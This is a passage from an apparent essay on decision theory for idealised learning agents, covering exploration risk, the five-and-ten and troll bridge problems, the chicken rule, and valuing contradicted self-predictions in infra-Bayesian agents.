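Some actions are too dangerous to try. Appel's examples in *Musings on Exploration* are launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward near the ground and overwriting one's own source code with random bits. If an agent has a one in a thousand chance of trying a fatal action at each decision, it has a 63 per cent chance of doing so within 1,000 decisions and a 99 per cent chance within 5,000. A reader replied that an agent could learn mostly from the exploration of simpler agents like itself. Appel answered that the standard rule would still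 make the agent explore forever.

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from exploration, because taking an action unpredictably can have different consequences from taking it as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard with an interviewer who can read its source code. A theft during exploration might go unpunished as a one-off, but nobody would hire an agent that stole whenever it benefited from stealing.

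*Two Major Obstacles* gives a similar case in which the agent earns a large reward if a predictor predicts that it will take the 5. Suppose the agent earns the amount it takes, plus 100 times the predicted probability that it takes the 5. While it almost always takes the 5, it earns about 105 per round, but about 110 in the rare rounds when it explores by taking the 10. It therefore learns to take the 10. The predicted probability of taking the 5 then drops to near zero, and the agent's earnings fall to about 10 per round.

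The agent could explore on a schedule that predictors can foresee, so that it learns what happens when they expect the action. But *Predictable Exploration* points out that the agent could foresee the schedule too. It would then know which action it was going to take, and its expectations for the other actions might again be undefined or badly wrong.

Appel would prefer an agent that explores only when it expects the knowledge to be worth the risk, as AIXI does, and that asks a human about possible traps. Ebtekar and Cohen's 2026 proposal, in which a mentor takes over when the agent's expected value drops too far, has a similar aim. Without such help, AIXI can get stuck. Leike and Hutter showed that with an unlucky choice of programming language, AIXI assigns a high prior probability to a world that punishes it forever for departing from a particular series of actions. AIXI then sticks to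 those actions, so it never learns that the punishment isn't real.

### Recent agents that predict themselves

In 2025, Meulemans and colleagues built a theory around idealised agents that predict their own future actions as well as their percepts. These agents can use what they learn about themselves to predict others that run similar algorithms, which lets them cooperate in cases where agents that treat themselves as separate from the world would not. Wyeth and Hutter also studied a version of AIXI in 2025 that predicts its actions and percepts together.

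Like Solomonoff's mixture, these agents' priors avoid the division by zero, but the cosmic ray problem shows why this may not be enough. The agent in that problem could always calculate the value of taking the $100, and it got −$400 when it gave a deliberate choice a probability of one in a million. A universal prior allows a better estimate, but the agent still has to take an action before experience can correct what it expects from that action.

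### Troll bridge

Troll bridge is a decision problem that tests the chicken rule and exploration together. An agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll, who will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying is worth 0 and the explosion is worth −10. In *Troll Bridge*, Demski credits the results about this problem to Sam Eisenstat.

In the probabilistic version, the agent gives probability zero to anything it can disprove. Under the chicken rule, it crosses if crossing has probability zero, and it stays if staying has probability zero. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected value, and stays if the values are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

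If the agent's logic is consistent, the chicken rule never applies, so crossing would be safe. But the agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose I can prove that crossing leads to −10. Suppose also that I cross.
2. I expected −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so I can't have crossed for the expected value. I must have crossed because of the chicken rule.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does lead to −10.
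4. So if I can prove that crossing leads to −10, it does. By Löb's theorem, I can prove that crossing leads to −10.

The agent stays, and the same argument would keep it from crossing even if the penalty for the explosion were only 0.000001. So it isn't weighing a small risk against a large gain. If it were, it would cross at that penalty unless it was more than 99.99999 per cent sure that its logic was inconsistent.

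Exploration doesn't help the agent if the troll also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses to explore. The agent can still prove that if it had proved that crossing was bad, it would cross only for a reason the troll punishes. A logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, earning 10 on each ordinary crossing, then find the proof and stop despite its good record.

A reader defended the agent's reasoning by arguing that an agent that can cross only after proving that crossing is safe has in effect proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent logic can do. Demski replies that a chess player should work out what a move leads to before deciding whether only a madman would play it. Otherwise the player may reject a move because it looks insane, when it looks insane only because the player always rejects it. This reply seems right, and the same mistake occurs in the cosmic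 ray problem.

Appel objects that troll bridge is unfair because the troll targets the agent's ability to run experiments, and one can design a troll to defeat almost any method of exploring. This is a good defence of the exploring agent, whose experiments the troll punishes. It works less well for the agent that only follows the chicken rule. If that agent's logic is consistent, the troll never has a reason to act, and the agent gives up 10 to avoid an explosion that would not have happened.

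The chicken rule therefore blocks the misleading proof in the five-and-ten problem but allows another one at the bridge. Dropping the rule would bring back the five-and-ten problem, which Demski considers much more common. According to *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, an agent can pass easily if it judges actions by some form of causal reasoning, since it then doesn't treat crossing as evidence about its own logic. The agent would still need a way to find the right causal model. A learning agent that does no logical reasoning can also pass if it starts out optimistic enough to cross without exploring.

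### Valuing a failed self-prediction at 1

Appel argues that the infra-Bayesian rule for conditioning on an action, which values a contradicted prediction at 1, dissolves the cosmic ray problem.

In Appel's version, the agent gets 0.4 for going left, 0.5 for going right and 0 if a ray hits it, whichever way it goes. Suppose the agent's single distribution assigns probability 0.999 to going left without a ray and 0.001 to going right because of one. Left is worth 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.4006. Right is worth 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 × 1 = 0.999. The agent goes right because it assigned such a high probability to going left.

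This is the correct choice, but the value of 0.999 doesn't depend on the reward for going right. If the reward for going right without a ray were 0.1, the agent would calculate the same value and make the wrong choice. Appel raises this problem too, saying that an agent shouldn't launch nuclear weapons just because it was almost certain that it wouldn't.

Updating the self-prediction does not fix this. Suppose rays are rare enough to ignore, and the agent sets its probability of going right, r, to the share of past rounds in which it did so. The agent then values right at 0.5r + (1 − r) and left at 0.4(1 − r) + r. Right looks better only while r is below about 0.55, so the agent ends up going right about 55 per cent of the time, although right always gives the higher reward. If the reward for going right were 0, the agent would still choose it about 38 per cent of the time.

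Appel's solution is to give the agent a set of distributions, with at least one that predicts each action. The worst case for an action then usually comes from a member that predicted it. The table compares the single distribution with two such sets:

| What the agent's model contains | Left | Right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One distribution: almost always left, and right only after a ray | 0.4006 | 0.999 | Right |
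| Two distributions: certainly left without a ray, or certainly right with a ray | 0.4 | 0 | Left |
| Two distributions: the agent means to go left, or means to go right, and a ray reverses either choice with probability 0.001 | 0.4006 | 0.5005 | Right |

The last model gives a sensible answer because it responds to the payoff for going right. If we lower that payoff to 0.1, the value of going right falls to about 0.10 and the agent goes left. So assigning the maximum value to contradictions does not solve the problem alone. The agent also needs a distribution in which it goes right deliberately, which the original agent lacked.

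Appel regards going left as correct under the middle model, because there, choosing right brings on the ray. But if that model is false, the agent still goes left every time and never discovers that going right is safe. If the agent gives both two-member models prior weight, and the false one's weight is below about 0.2, it goes right and finds out. Above that, it keeps going left, and its experience gives it almost no evidence about which of the two models is true. Aryal and colleagues' 2026 experiments don't settle how well a learning agent would handle this, because the researchers gave their agent the hypotheses it needed for Newcomb's problem.

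### When defying a prediction is harmless

An agent can safely defy a prediction about itself if the prediction depends on the agent's choice and the agent's model describes what happens when it chooses differently. Soares and Fallenstein's agent meets this condition when it judges its own actions, because any proof that it would refuse an action would make it take that action. Appel's last model meets it too, since for each action one of the distributions predicts that the agent will take that action and gives a realistic payoff.

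The agent exploits a contradiction when the prediction is about something its choice can't change. For example, the agent that kept probing the machine could not cause the missing outcomes by choosing to probe.

A prediction about an action can hide a fact of this kind. Suppose CHECK requires the agent to open a panel on the printing machine, and every hypothesis gives CHECK a probability of zero. If the probability is zero only because the hypotheses predict that the agent will choose CONTINUE, the agent can open the panel anyway and collect 0.6. But if the panel is locked, an agent that values contradictions at 1 will pull at it, get nothing, and value the next attempt at 1 again. The designer can prevent this by treating "the agent tries the panel" as the action and "the panel opens" as an observation. The agent can then have a hypothesis in which it tries the panel and the panel stays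 shut, which gives the attempt a value of 0.
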